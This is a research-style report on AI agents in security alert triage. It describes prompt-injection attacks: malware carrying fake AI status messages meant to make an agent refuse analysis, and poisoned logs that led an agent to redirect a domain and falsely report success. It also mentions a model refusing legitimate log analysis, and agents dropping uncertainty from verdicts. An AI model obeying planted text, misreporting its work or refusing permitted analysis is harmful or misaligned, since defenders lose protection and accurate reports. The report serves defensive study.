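*macOS.Gaslight*, a June 2026 report by SentinelOne's research team, SentinelLABS, describes Mac malware designed in part to disrupt AI analysis. The malware steals browser data and stored passwords and lets its operators run commands. The researchers attribute it with high confidence to a group of attackers aligned with North Korea.

The file contains 38 fabricated system messages that imitate an AI triage system's status reports. They describe expired credentials, a lack of memory, a full disk and repeated failures, apparently to make an AI agent treat its session as unreliable and abandon or refuse the analysis. The earlier examples that SentinelLABS lists each relied on a single block of text. One of them, in the leaked code of the Shai-Hulud malware, was meant to stop Claude Code from examining the malware.

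Gaslight is good evidence that real attackers now expect AI agents to read what they leave behind, but much weaker evidence that the method works. SentinelLABS analysed the program without running it, reports no test of the messages on an AI tool, and names no organisation whose analysis failed because of them. The messages are inside the malware file, so they would reach an agent that examines the file but might not reach one that reads only logs.

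An intruder benefits from making an agent give up if the surrounding software then closes the alert. Agents sometimes refuse even without prompt injection. According to the security newsletter tl;dr sec, Claude models refused to analyse logs from the July attack on Hugging Face because of their safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity.

At DEF CON on 9 August 2026, researchers from Tenet Security, a start-up that sells protection against rogue AI agents, presented a technique they call Ghostjacking. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes a demonstration in which the researchers sent a malicious request to a website protected by Cloudflare, whose firewall blocked the request and logged its text. When an analyst asked an AI agent to review the event, the agent followed instructions planted in the logged text, redirected the organisation's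 domain to the attackers and reported the problem as solved.

Tenet says this worked 9 times out of 10 against Claude Code. If that means ten trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 56 to nearly 100 per cent. In a second demonstration, the researchers planted a false alert using a publicly exposed key for the monitoring service Datadog. An agent that investigated the alert ran their command and leaked cloud credentials. In a third, the AI agent of the error-tracking service Sentry passed a corrupted conclusion to another agent.

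Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) reports that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable, based on 42 per cent of them using Cloudflare and 48 per cent using Datadog. To be vulnerable, a company would also need an agent that reads the affected logs and has permission to change something important, and the article doesn't say how many have one. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* (2026) notes that all the reported attacks were controlled laboratory tests and that nobody had confirmed one against a working system. PointGuard AI sells defences against such attacks, so it had no commercial reason to play them down.

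The demonstrations show that a model's good score on a fixed set of injections doesn't guarantee that it will resist others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command in LogJack, yet Tenet found wording that usually worked on Claude Code, although SecurityWeek doesn't say which model was running. In another laboratory test, Tenet used one AI agent to devise an attack on a second, and the attacking agent learned from each refusal what wording the second would accept. Real intruders can prepare in the same way if they can buy access to the model their target uses.

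### What each defence leaves open

The most direct defence is to separate data from instructions. Pandey and Bhujang did this by marking each log field and telling the model that the field's contents were untrusted. This reduced the success rate of false claims of authority in labelling from 68 to 15 per cent. It was much less effective against imitated layouts, which still corrupted 75 per cent of summaries. The marks are also text, and the model can fail to follow them.

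Other designs enforce the separation in ordinary code. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions Microsoft's FIDES, which controls how information flows through an agent system. wal.sh's *Tainted Data in LLM Pipelines* describes CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design in which a model plans the steps and a conventional program restricts how each piece of data can be used. Such a program can stop a log entry from triggering a command even if the entry fools a model.

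Code that separates data from instructions protects an agent's actions better than its judgement, because the verdict must still depend on the log. If an intruder's text claims that the activity is an approved security test, the model may accept the claim as fact without ever treating it as an instruction.

Filters that look for injected text have trouble recognising it among normal log entries. Shah tested three filters on his 32 malicious extracts, and none caught more than one extract, although all three recognised the same text when he presented it without the surrounding log format. Karanjai and colleagues split injected text across several log entries, which can evade a filter that checks one entry at a time. This method succeeded in 76.4 per cent of their tests.

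When Pandey and Bhujang's filter found suspicious text, it replaced the text with a placeholder and passed the rest to the model. That can remove useful evidence, because an attempt to instruct the centre's AI is a strong sign of an attack. Escalating the alert with its original text would be safer, as long as the filter rarely matches harmless entries. If it matched 1 per cent of them, analysts in the running example would receive about 100 extra cases a day.

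Even if its model is corrupted, an agent that must choose from fixed labels or sentences can't invent a reassuring explanation or copy an intruder's text into a report. But "benign" has to be one of the choices, and that label is often all the intruder needs. When Pandey and Bhujang restricted the output as well as marking the fields, false claims of authority succeeded in 33 per cent of labels, compared with 15 per cent when they only marked the fields. They suggest that restricting the choices made the model choose "benign" more often, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

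Facts such as addresses and computer names need a different safeguard. If software had copied them directly from the original record into the case, LevelBlue's injections could not have changed the copies, whatever the model wrote in its summary.

Pandey and Bhujang also recommend requiring the model to cite specific fields in support of any benign verdict. They did not test this, and it would fail if the model could cite a field that the intruder wrote, so the evidence should come from a record the intruder is unlikely to control. To dismiss the alert on the finance clerk's laptop, for example, the agent might have to show that the document is identical to the finance department's stored template. A claim of approved testing would need a matching entry in the centre's schedule. Requiring such evidence would also prevent some dismissals that rest only on an empty search. It would not stop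 an intruder who had taken over an account that can edit the template or the schedule, and it would send analysts more harmless cases whenever those records were incomplete.

Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the damage when the other defences fail. The agents in Tenet's demonstrations could read outsiders' text and act on the organisation's systems. Shah notes that an agent that can only read logs and describe resources can't run an intruder's code, even if an injection succeeds. Removing a tool is also more dependable than telling the model not to use it. When Shah instructed the models not to carry out fixes, most of them stopped running planted commands, but Llama 3.3 70B still ran them in 30.0 per cent of trials.

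Tenet recommends blocking agents' outbound network connections by default and having a person approve every command. Approval is especially valuable for containment commands, because an intruder who could trigger one might shut down a machine that costs $1 million to interrupt. The approver needs to see the original records, because an injection that corrupts the agent's proposed command may also corrupt its explanation.

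An agent that can't run commands may still be able to close alerts, which is enough to hide an intruder. People can't approve every closure, so a centre could require approval only when the benign verdict depends on text an outsider might have written.

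## What happens when one agent's output feeds another?

An agent that reads another agent's conclusion can repeat a mistake without seeing the evidence that would expose it, even if no intruder has planted text in the logs. Centres already chain agents this way. Elastic's pipeline, for example, passes an alert from a triage agent to specialised investigators and then to an agent that writes the final verdict. Dividing the work can also reduce errors, but the benefit depends on whether the later agents misjudge different alerts from the earlier ones.

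### One wrong verdict, passed along

Suppose the Word document on the finance clerk's laptop came from an intruder. The triage agent finds that 40 other finance laptops ran PowerShell from Word that night, and infers that the exchange-rate template caused the alert. It tries to compare the clerk's document with the template, but the logs don't contain the document's fingerprint. In its working notes, the agent records the template as the likely explanation and lists the document as unchecked. In its closing summary, it writes only that a finance template fetched exchange rates and that the activity was benign.

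Two days later, a rule flags an administrator's account signing in to a server from the same laptop. A correlation agent, which combines alerts about the same machine, user or address, retrieves the closed case. If the summary had mentioned the unchecked document, the two alerts together would suggest a break-in followed by a stolen password. Because the summary left it out, the laptop looks clean, so the agent concludes that an administrator was helping the clerk and closes the second alert too.

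The first closure may also affect later decisions. Other agents may retrieve it as a precedent when a similar alert arrives. An engineer may write a suppression rule that keeps such alerts out of the queue, or a developer may use the closure as an example of harmless activity when training a future model.

| Step | What can go wrong | Where researchers have measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | The doubt disappears | News articles and general questions |
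| Next agent | It accepts the claim as fact | General tests of several agents |
| Second opinion | It repeats the error or adds one | Recorded security telemetry |
| Precedent | Old closures count as new evidence | Nowhere found; inferred from product designs |
| Suppression rule | Later attacks raise no alert | Nowhere found; inferred |
| Training label | A new model learns the mistake | Nowhere found for agents' closures; inferred |

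No published study was found that follows an error through all these steps in a working centre.

### How doubt disappears

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "confidence laundering" for cases where an agent makes an uncertain decision but passes on only the result, without the uncertainty, and the next agent treats it as reliable. For example, a triage agent can record the same "benign" verdict whether the evidence is overwhelming or only narrowly favours it.

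Shi and colleagues mainly argue a position, but their paper includes small experiments in which every model tested was less overconfident when it received a signal of the earlier agent's uncertainty. They propose passing on part of the first model's internal state, which in one small model carried more information about uncertainty than a score or a written explanation did. A centre that rents a commercial model usually can't read its internal state, so it would have to rely on scores and text.

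When one agent passes text to another, expressions of uncertainty can disappear quickly. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had Gemini 3.0 Flash relay a 195-word news article through 100 steps, each time with an instruction to share the important parts. They repeated the process 100 times and found that, on average, about nine of the 26 details they tracked survived. The place name always survived, but hedged statements had a half-life of one step, so about half were gone after a single relay. The article contained only two hedges, so the exact rate is uncertain, but a security pipeline with two or three hand-offs could plausibly lose a warning in the same way.

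Relaying can also make a text sound less certain. In a second experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara relayed ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain, and all ten moved towards a moderate level of confidence. A similar pipeline might make a tentative decision to close an alert sound firmer and an urgent warning sound milder, and either change could hide an attack.

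Adding a confidence score may not solve the problem. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) warns that a score can be passed on while the information about what it refers to is lost. For example, a triage agent might be 90 per cent sure that the finance department uses such a template, and the next agent might read this as 90 per cent confidence that the clerk's document was harmless.

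The second agent's confidence is a poor guide to the first agent's. *Lost in Communication*, a workshop paper, measured the uncertainty of both agents in a relay and found only a weak correlation, even when the relayed content stayed the same. An agent that correlates alerts can therefore be confident in its reasoning even when the summary it started from was a guess.

Sending the full record of the investigation would preserve the doubt, but the next model might not use it. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) found that models can struggle to use even complete messages. A short required field listing what the agent could not check might work better in triage, but this is untested.

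### Precedents, suppression rules and training labels

Elastic's agents receive the outcomes of similar cases before they start, which helps them recognise benign triggers. The danger is that they may count one decision many times. Suppose the evidence in a new alert leaves the odds of an attack at 1 to 9, and each earlier closure of a similar alert justifiably halves the odds. Ten independent closures would reduce them to:

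1/9 × (1/2)¹⁰ = about 1 to 9,200

But if an agent reached nine of those closures by copying the first, those nine add no evidence, and the odds of an attack should be 1 to 18. If a missed attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless escalation, the agent should escalate at 1 to 18 and dismiss at 1 to 9,200. A language model doesn't normally calculate odds like this, but a list of ten matching closures could still make it more likely to dismiss the alert. Recording whether a person examined the evidence or an agent cited an earlier case would help separate the original decision from its copies.

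A suppression rule does more damage than a precedent, because it removes alerts before any later agent can review them. If the rule matched one of the 10 real alerts on the invented day, only 9 would reach the queue, and the share of the day's 12 malicious events that raise an alert would fall from 83 to 75 per cent. Recall in triage would not reveal the loss. A rule limited to the template's exact fingerprint would have let the intruder's document through to triage.

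Errors in training labels can be hard to notice in a large dataset. In the running example, an agent with Direct-Prompt's miss rate of 40.4 per cent would receive 300 real alerts over 30 days and label about 121 of them benign. Those 121 would make up only 0.04 per cent of some 299,500 benign labels, so the dataset would look almost free of errors. A model that learned every label would score 100 per cent against those labels and still miss the same 40 per cent of attacks.

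Some systems do learn from past decisions. Wei and colleagues describe one, AACT, which imitates analysts' actions to close benign alerts automatically, and say such systems have low miss rates. If a developer calculates the miss rate from the same analysts' decisions, the rate has the same weakness as Elastic's agreement rate.

### Filters in series

When an alert must pass several stages to reach a person, each stage is another chance to lose it. If *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ are the shares of attacks that each stage passes on, then:

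recall of the whole chain = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × *r*₃

Suppose fixed queries pass on 95 per cent of attack alerts, then a triage agent and a correlation agent in turn each pass on 90 per cent of those they receive. The chain keeps 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, or 77 per cent, of attack alerts. In the running example, about 7.7 of the 10 real alerts reach an analyst, which is 64 per cent of the day's 12 malicious events. For a three-stage chain to keep 95 per cent of attacks, each stage would have to keep about 98.3 per cent.

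Centres accept these losses because each stage also removes harmless alerts, and those reductions multiply too. If each stage passed on a tenth of the harmless alerts it received, only 10 of the original 9,990 would remain.

A centre has to measure each stage's rate on the attacks that the previous stage passed on. If it tests every stage separately on the same set of attacks, the product of their rates is only an estimate. Shared weaknesses reduce the total loss in a series, so the chain would keep 90 per cent of attacks if all the stages failed on the same ones, but only 75 per cent if they all failed on different ones.

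### Reviewers in parallel

Shared weaknesses raise the miss rate when several agents examine the same alert and any one of them can escalate it. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of attacks. Together they miss only 4 per cent if their errors are independent, but still 20 per cent if they both miss the same attacks.

The five methods in ALERT-BENCH allow a direct test of independence, because each investigated the same 225 attack alerts. Using the number each method missed, the expected number missed by all five would be:

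225 × (91/225) × (115/225) × (116/225) × (122/225) × (158/225) = about 9

Tsegai and colleagues found that all five methods missed the same 26 attacks and caught the same 32. If the methods had succeeded or failed independently, we would expect all five to catch only about 4 of the same attacks. Some overlap would occur even among unrelated reviewers, because some alerts are harder than others. Twenty of the 26 missed attacks came from the WordPress scan. But the methods also used the same model and search tools, so one weakness could affect all of them.

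Combining the methods would still have helped. Escalating every alert that at least one method escalated would have caught 199 of the 225 attacks, or 88 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the best single method. It would also have created more needless work, by escalating 143 of the 1,022 harmless alerts. At that rate, the running example's analysts would receive about 1,400 harmless alerts a day.

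Majority voting reduces that burden but can lose the benefit, because it makes the more common verdict more likely and so helps only when each voter is right more than half the time. A single ReAct run missed about 52 per cent of attacks. Self-Consistency takes a majority vote of three runs, which would still miss about 52 per cent even if the runs were independent. It actually missed 54.2 per cent.

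General tests also suggest that groups of agents have little protection against a mistake in the information they all share. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave false information to groups of agents answering questions from several documents. They tested three models in six arrangements, including voting, debate and a hierarchy. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points when every agent received the false information, but by only about 2 to 4 points when one agent did. In a security centre, an outdated asset list could mislead every reviewer, and adding reviewers who consult the same list would not correct the error.

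### Asking an agent to check itself

The reviewer most closely related to an investigating agent is the same agent, rereading its own investigation. Two of the ALERT-BENCH methods used this kind of review, and the table shows how many verdicts their reviews changed.

| Method | Errors repaired | Correct verdicts broken | Attacks caught before review | Attacks caught after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
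| Self-Refine | 16 | 79 | 116 | 110 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 25 | 132 | 121 | 67 |

Self-Refine's review mostly changed dismissals into escalations, and these changes were usually wrong. Needless escalations rose from 8 to 65, and the method caught slightly fewer attacks than before. In 74 of its 95 reversals, the agent retrieved no new records and was reinterpreting evidence it had already seen. The figures for attacks caught are derived from the method's other published scores.

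Chain-of-Verification's review step raised the miss rate from 46 to 70 per cent. A centre that added this step as a precaution would have missed almost half the attacks the agent had caught at first. A newer model might review its work better, but these results are a good reason to measure verdicts before and after a review step.

### AIDA's separate roles

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA to avoid this problem by giving investigation, criticism and judgement to separate agents. It has four roles:

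- The Strategist decides what evidence to look for. After at most five searches in a round, it must propose a verdict and cite the records that support it.
- The Executor runs the searches. It is ordinary software, and records separately whether a search returned records, found none or failed.
- The Adversary receives the evidence and the proposed verdict, but not the Strategist's private reasoning. It looks for contradictions and missing evidence, and cannot search for itself.
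- The Judge makes the final decision or asks the Strategist for more evidence, up to a limit of three rounds.

The agents share a ledger, and the software adds entries to it without overwriting old ones. A search that finds nothing stays in the ledger as an open question unless it helps establish a harmless explanation. The Judge can escalate an alert only if there is concrete evidence of malicious activity, and can dismiss one only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless or the investigation was complete enough to justify closing the alert.

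In one case, an employee's account logged in to the mail server seven times in three minutes. The Strategist agent proposed with 95 per cent confidence that this was an attack, because the logins came too quickly for a person to have made them. The Adversary agent noted that all seven logins had succeeded and had come from one internal address, a pattern that a mail program could also produce by repeatedly reconnecting. The Judge agent accepted this explanation and correctly dismissed the alert.

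On the main ALERT-BENCH sample, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1 per cent) and wrongly escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. It was the only method that made about twice as many searches before a dismissal as before an escalation. Only ten of its investigations of attack alerts included an empty search, compared with at least 97 for every other method, but four of those ten ended in a wrong dismissal.

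The separate roles don't explain most of the fall in the miss rate. With GPT-4.1, the Judge changed the Strategist's verdict in 31 cases, and in all of them the Strategist had wrongly proposed escalating a harmless alert. The Strategist's own proposals therefore already had the 3.1 per cent miss rate. The 300-alert test described earlier, in which the Strategist worked alone as the single agent, also supports this. The researchers tried other combinations of roles, all of which included the Executor.

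| Agents | Attack alerts caught, out of 54 | Harmless alerts escalated, out of 246 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 50 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 51 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 52 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 50 | 1 | 36,988 |

The full system caught no more attacks than the Strategist alone, but it made fewer needless escalations. Removing the Judge and letting the Adversary decide caused a statistically clear fall in the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Removing the Adversary did not cause a clear fall, and it cut token use by more than half. The evidence therefore supports a separate judge more clearly than a separate critic. The lower miss rate probably comes mainly from the instructions and the way evidence is organised, both discussed earlier.

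Separating the agents also doesn't make up for evidence that none of them retrieved. In the second recording, when the Strategist's search returned only the original alert, the Adversary and the Judge read the same incomplete ledger and agreed with the dismissal. Any misleading text an intruder had planted in those records would also have reached all three agents.

In the main test, AIDA caught 217 of 220 website-scan alerts but only one of the other five alerts, the same number as Direct-Prompt. Three of its seven misses were the alerts whose log lines were almost identical to harmless ones. Because AIDA missed four of the five other alerts, its overall catch rate of 97 per cent may not hold for more advanced intrusions.

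### AIDA at a realistic base rate

AIDA wrongly escalated about 1.2 per cent of harmless alerts. At that rate, it would send analysts in the running example about 117 harmless alerts a day along with 9.7 real ones. Its precision would be about 8 per cent, compared with 95 per cent in the benchmark, where attacks were far more common.

Compared with Direct-Prompt, AIDA would catch 3.7 more attack alerts a day but escalate 107 more cases needlessly, or about 29 for each extra attack alert caught. AIDA would still be the better choice if missing an attack alert did more than 29 times as much harm as a needless escalation, provided the centre had enough analysts to read the extra cases.

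The Judge also looks more valuable at this scale. If the Strategist's 31 mistaken escalations had gone ahead, needless cases would rise from 117 to about 420 a day. At AIDA's reported cost of $0.109 per alert, running the whole system on 10,000 alerts a day would cost about $1,090, probably less than paying analysts to review the 300 cases the Judge removed.

### CORTEX and the choice of specialists

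CORTEX divides the work by type of activity. An orchestrator manages the process, and a behaviour-analysis agent sends each alert to one or more of seven workflows, such as those for unusual file access or changed credentials. Agents in each workflow collect evidence and apply set criteria. The workflow for impossible travel, for example, looks for logins more than 500 miles apart with too little time to travel between them. A final agent combines the results and escalates the alert if any workflow escalates it.

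In this design, several workflows can examine an alert in parallel, and one warning is enough to escalate it. But the behaviour-analysis agent runs first, and if it sends an attack to the wrong workflow, the right specialist never examines it.

Wei and colleagues tested CORTEX on investigations collected from working centres, which makes the data more realistic than a staged attack.

| System | F1 score for alerts that need action | Reported false-positive rate | Tokens per alert | Median time |
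|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent with tools | 0.66 | 24.9% | 4,152 | 45 seconds |
| CORTEX | 0.78 | 14.2% | 23,600 | 152 seconds |

The reported false-positive rate is hard to interpret because the paper's description bases it on alerts that the system labelled as needing no action but that were labelled otherwise in the data. Read literally, those are missed attacks. If the figure has its usual meaning, CORTEX would escalate about 1,420 harmless alerts a day in the running example. The paper doesn't report recall separately, so it's unclear how many attacks CORTEX would miss.

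CORTEX had higher F1 scores, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using several agents, because CORTEX also had calibrated procedures for each type of alert and made more than twice as many tool calls. A single agent with the same procedures might achieve some of the gain with fewer resources. Wei and colleagues prevented the agents from carrying information between alerts, so their results don't show whether precedents spread mistakes.

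### When errors circulate

General studies of agents show that a false claim can spread much further than one hand-off. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) introduced a single false claim into groups of agents connected in chains, through a central hub or directly to one another. In their fitted results, 82 to 100 per cent of the agents eventually adopted it. Agents that adopted the claim rarely dropped it.

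Their model gives a condition for an error to grow at first:

*β* × *ρ* > *δ*

Here *β* is the chance that a claim passes along one connection in a round, *δ* is the chance that an agent drops it, and *ρ* measures how strongly the connections feed back into one another. In a pipeline that runs only forward, *ρ* is zero, so an error may reach the end but doesn't circulate. If the pipeline reuses its own closures as precedents, it creates a loop and *ρ* is at least 1. The error can then grow whenever agents are more likely to pass it on than to drop it. Xie and colleagues did not study security alerts, so applying their work to precedents is an inference. It suggests that a centre should be more careful about reusing closures than about adding one more stage.

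Some papers express the danger as a single multiplier, which is easy to misuse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) defines error amplification on a task as the error rate of a group of agents divided by that of one agent. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites factors of 17.2 for agents that work independently and 4.4 for those with a central coordinator. Since no error rate can exceed 100 per cent, a factor of 17.2 under the first paper's definition is possible only if a single agent is wrong less than 6 per cent of the time. It therefore cannot apply to an agent that misses 40 per cent of attacks.

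Information about earlier agents can help predict where a later one will fail. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that exchanges between agents helped predict failures beyond what the evidence available to the receiving agent could predict. Tracking risk across several steps improved the ranking of right and wrong outputs by only 0.03, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A risk score could help choose which closed alerts to recheck, but those alerts would still need rechecking.

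### Checking claims before they change form

Where a check sits in the pipeline can matter as much as its quality. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested a chain of four agents that researched, analysed, wrote and reviewed answers about company finances. They altered 346 figures in the first agent's output. GPT-4o, working without the source documents, identified 72.0 per cent of the false figures at that stage but only 50.9 per cent in the final text. By then, a wrong cost might have been used to calculate a growth rate, which was then used to explain the company's performance.

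In a second experiment, software compared the figures with reference values. When it checked the output at every hand-off and passed corrections on, 16.2 per cent of the false figures survived. With a check only at the end, 58.4 per cent survived, barely fewer than the 60.7 per cent with no check. The check at the first hand-off was by far the most useful, and caught 75.4 per cent of the errors on its own.

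The comparison exaggerates the advantage of early checks, because the software at the end could detect errors but not correct them. A final check that sent the report back for revision might have done much better. Early correction was also incomplete in about a third of the cases it caught, where the next agent removed the false figure without supplying the correct one.

A security centre has no reference value for whether an alert is harmless, but it can check many of the facts behind a verdict. In the finance clerk's case, software could check the triage agent's summary against its search results and find that the agent never compared the document with the template. This check is best done before the summary reaches the correlation agent. After that, the only claim left may be that the laptop is clean, with no record of the missing comparison.

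## Which oversight arrangements let people catch the errors?

Software can check an agent's summary against its search results, but a person still has to judge whether the alert was safe to close. People can correct a decision only if they see it and have time to examine it. A centre can have someone approve every verdict, review only the cases the agent escalates, audit a sample of the alerts it closed, or supervise its actions and reverse them if necessary.

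The table assumes one reviewer with an eight-hour shift and an agent that performs like Direct-Prompt. In the running example, this agent would escalate 16 of the 10,000 daily alerts, including 6 of the 10 real ones, and close the other 4 real ones.

| Arrangement | What the reviewer sees | Time available | Errors the reviewer can catch | Errors that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every verdict | All 10,000 alerts, before any verdict takes effect | 2.9 seconds each | In principle, any wrong verdict | Most of them, at that speed |
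| Review escalations only | 16 cases | 30 minutes each | Needless escalations | All 4 wrong closures |
| Audit closed alerts | A sample of 48 closures | 10 minutes each | Wrong closures in the sample | Wrong closures outside it |
| Supervise and reverse | Actions already taken, such as isolated machines | Until the action does serious harm | Wrongful containment | Wrong closures, which interrupt nobody |

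No arrangement in the table covers the 2 malicious events a day that raise no alert.

### Approving every verdict

Requiring human approval of every verdict is impractical for 10,000 alerts, because examining them properly would take the 208 daily shifts that the centre adopted an agent to avoid. A reviewer who examines 48 alerts and approves the rest without checking them has audited about 0.5 per cent of the queue, but the log still shows 10,000 human approvals.

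A trade article in Intersec (2026) describes analysts who once struggled with endless notifications and now face a stream of automated decisions to approve. It warns that fatigue can return, with analysts accepting these decisions by default. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar worry from interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations. One SOC manager expected colleagues to skip a review because the model had worked well so far, then to skip it again, until the model was making decisions without anyone noticing the change.

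Participants in almost all the interviews gave over-reliance the highest risk rating, and a few admitted that they didn't always check a model's output. The ratings are opinions, and the interviewers may have made over-reliance more prominent by listing it among five risks to assess. Still, people rarely volunteer that they skip checks, so it probably happens more often than participants admitted.

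### Why escalations cannot reveal a closed attack

Suppose 6 attack alerts arrive on Monday and the agent escalates them all. On Tuesday 10 arrive, and it escalates 6 and closes 4. If it also escalates 10 harmless alerts each day, the reviewer sees 6 real cases and 10 harmless ones on both days. Even careful study of Tuesday's 16 cases would not reveal the 4 attacks the agent closed. A fall in the number of real cases over several months might be a warning, but fewer attacks would produce the same fall.

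Reviewing only escalations can also make the agent worse, because every correction concerns a needless escalation. Suppose engineers respond by making the agent less suspicious, so that it escalates 5 harmless alerts instead of 10 but misses 5 of 10 attacks instead of 4. The reviewers see precision rise from 37.5 to 50 per cent, but they don't see the additional missed attack.

Microsoft's phishing-triage agent works this way in normal use. It closes emails it judges harmless, and analysts review only the ones it judges malicious. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) calls this the "resolve-benign" protocol, and describes an experiment with 167 security analysts, each of whom triaged 25 emails. The researchers randomly assigned the analysts to three groups:

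- 52 analysts received the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- 56 received them in an order based on the agent's verdicts, and saw each verdict with a short reason and information about the agent's accuracy.
- 59 received them in that same order, but without any sign that an agent had been involved.

Comparing the last two groups separates the effect of seeing a verdict from the benefit of a well-sorted queue. The analysts who saw verdicts also had to triage the emails the agent had judged harmless, so they could catch mistakes that analysts would not see in normal use of the product.

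SecureWorld's *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One* reports that analysts using the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute and gave verdicts that were 77 per cent more accurate. They also spent 53 per cent more time on the malicious emails. This is good evidence that an agent can direct analysts' attention to the right cases.

However, the number of malicious emails found per minute is a poor measure of safety because it can rise while attacks get through. An analyst who reads 25 emails in 25 minutes and finds all 3 malicious ones finds 0.12 per minute. If an agent passes on only 3 of those emails, 2 of them malicious, the analyst finds 2 in 3 minutes, or 0.67 per minute. The rate is more than five times as high, but one of the 3 malicious emails never reached the analyst.

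### Do analysts accept wrong advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the tool did not flag. An analyst makes an error of commission by approving a wrong "benign" verdict, and an error of omission by never looking at a compromised laptop because no agent flagged it. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied how people respond to each kind of failure when it first occurs after a long run of correct results. A triage agent creates the same conditions, because nearly all of its closures are right.

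There is little direct evidence about security analysts. Tilbury and Flowerday (2024) reviewed how centres use automation and argued that more of it raises the risk of automation bias, but they did not run an experiment. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few studies examine how confidence signals affect escalation decisions. One of the few, *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses*, had participants use an AI triage tool in simulated scenarios. The wording of explanations and the frequency of high-confidence alerts could make participants rely too much on the tool or remain sceptical of it. A centre could therefore change how often its analysts catch errors by redesigning the tool's display.

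*LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (Help Net Security, 2025) reports a study in which people with a language model's help did better on routine tasks, such as spotting phishing. On harder tasks, such as choosing defences against advanced attackers, they sometimes followed the model's wrong suggestions. This risk is therefore greatest in the difficult cases that a centre most needs people to check.

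*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) provides a more exact measurement, from medicine. Medical experts judged whether a value in a tissue sample was above or below 25 per cent, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their answer. They switched to the AI's side in 67 of 560 assessments. In 29 of those the AI corrected a mistake, but in 38 (7 per cent of all assessments) it led them to abandon a correct answer. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so the experts must have given in to more than 7 per cent of the wrong advice they received. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

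Other research suggests that professionals resist bad advice better than the general public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All of those four tested experts on tasks from their own field, while many of the other nine used paid online participants who had little reason to check the AI's advice. Security analysts are experts, but they also have little reason to check advice if their centre rewards them for closing tickets quickly.

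### What analysts do with a model's answers

Analysts who can choose how to use a language model mostly ask it for explanations. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the managed security provider eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31 per cent of the queries concerned commands, often asking what one did, and 22 per cent asked for help with writing. Only about 4 per cent asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious.

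Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer evidence that lets them decide for themselves. Another explanation is that the analysts knew GPT-4 could not answer, since it had no access to the centre's systems. Use was also very uneven, with 34 of the 45 analysts in the low-usage group and one making about 600 queries. The study didn't measure whether the analysts' decisions were right, so it provides little evidence of how they would treat an agent that investigates every alert and gives a verdict unasked. CSIRO, the Australian research agency involved in the study, plans a follow-up with two years of data.

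For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), two doctoral students worked in a university's SOC for 14 months and built an agent, the Companion, that searched its logs and drafted a report with a verdict. Six experienced analysts then used it voluntarily on 108 real tickets. They reused at least part of the draft's text on 91 per cent of tickets, but kept the verdict on 67 per cent and the recommended action on 69 per cent. One analyst caught an invented domain name by asking the Companion where the name had come from.

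These figures show that the analysts changed some of the Companion's verdicts, nearly always to benign. They closed as benign seven alerts that the Companion had labelled malicious and 26 of the 40 it had labelled uncertain. The published counts imply that they accepted all 38 of its benign verdicts.

Nobody independently checked the 38 benign verdicts. They may all have been correct, because most alerts are harmless, but an analyst who accepted every one without reading it would have produced the same result. The study provides good evidence that analysts question a model's warnings, but almost none that they would catch an attack the model wrongly marked as benign.

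Analysts also deleted the Companion's statements of uncertainty from 26 reports, sometimes with good reason. Fifteen of the uncertain alerts they closed involved a tunnelling service that the analysts knew students commonly use, information the Companion didn't have. But a later reader, whether a person or another agent, would see a firm verdict with no record of the local knowledge behind it.

### Will junior analysts lose the skills to check?

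Oversight depends on people who can recognise an attack without the agent's help, and analysts have traditionally learned to do this by triaging alerts. Closing harmless alerts teaches a newcomer what is normal on the centre's network. If an agent takes over that work, the centre may eventually run short of people who can audit the agent.

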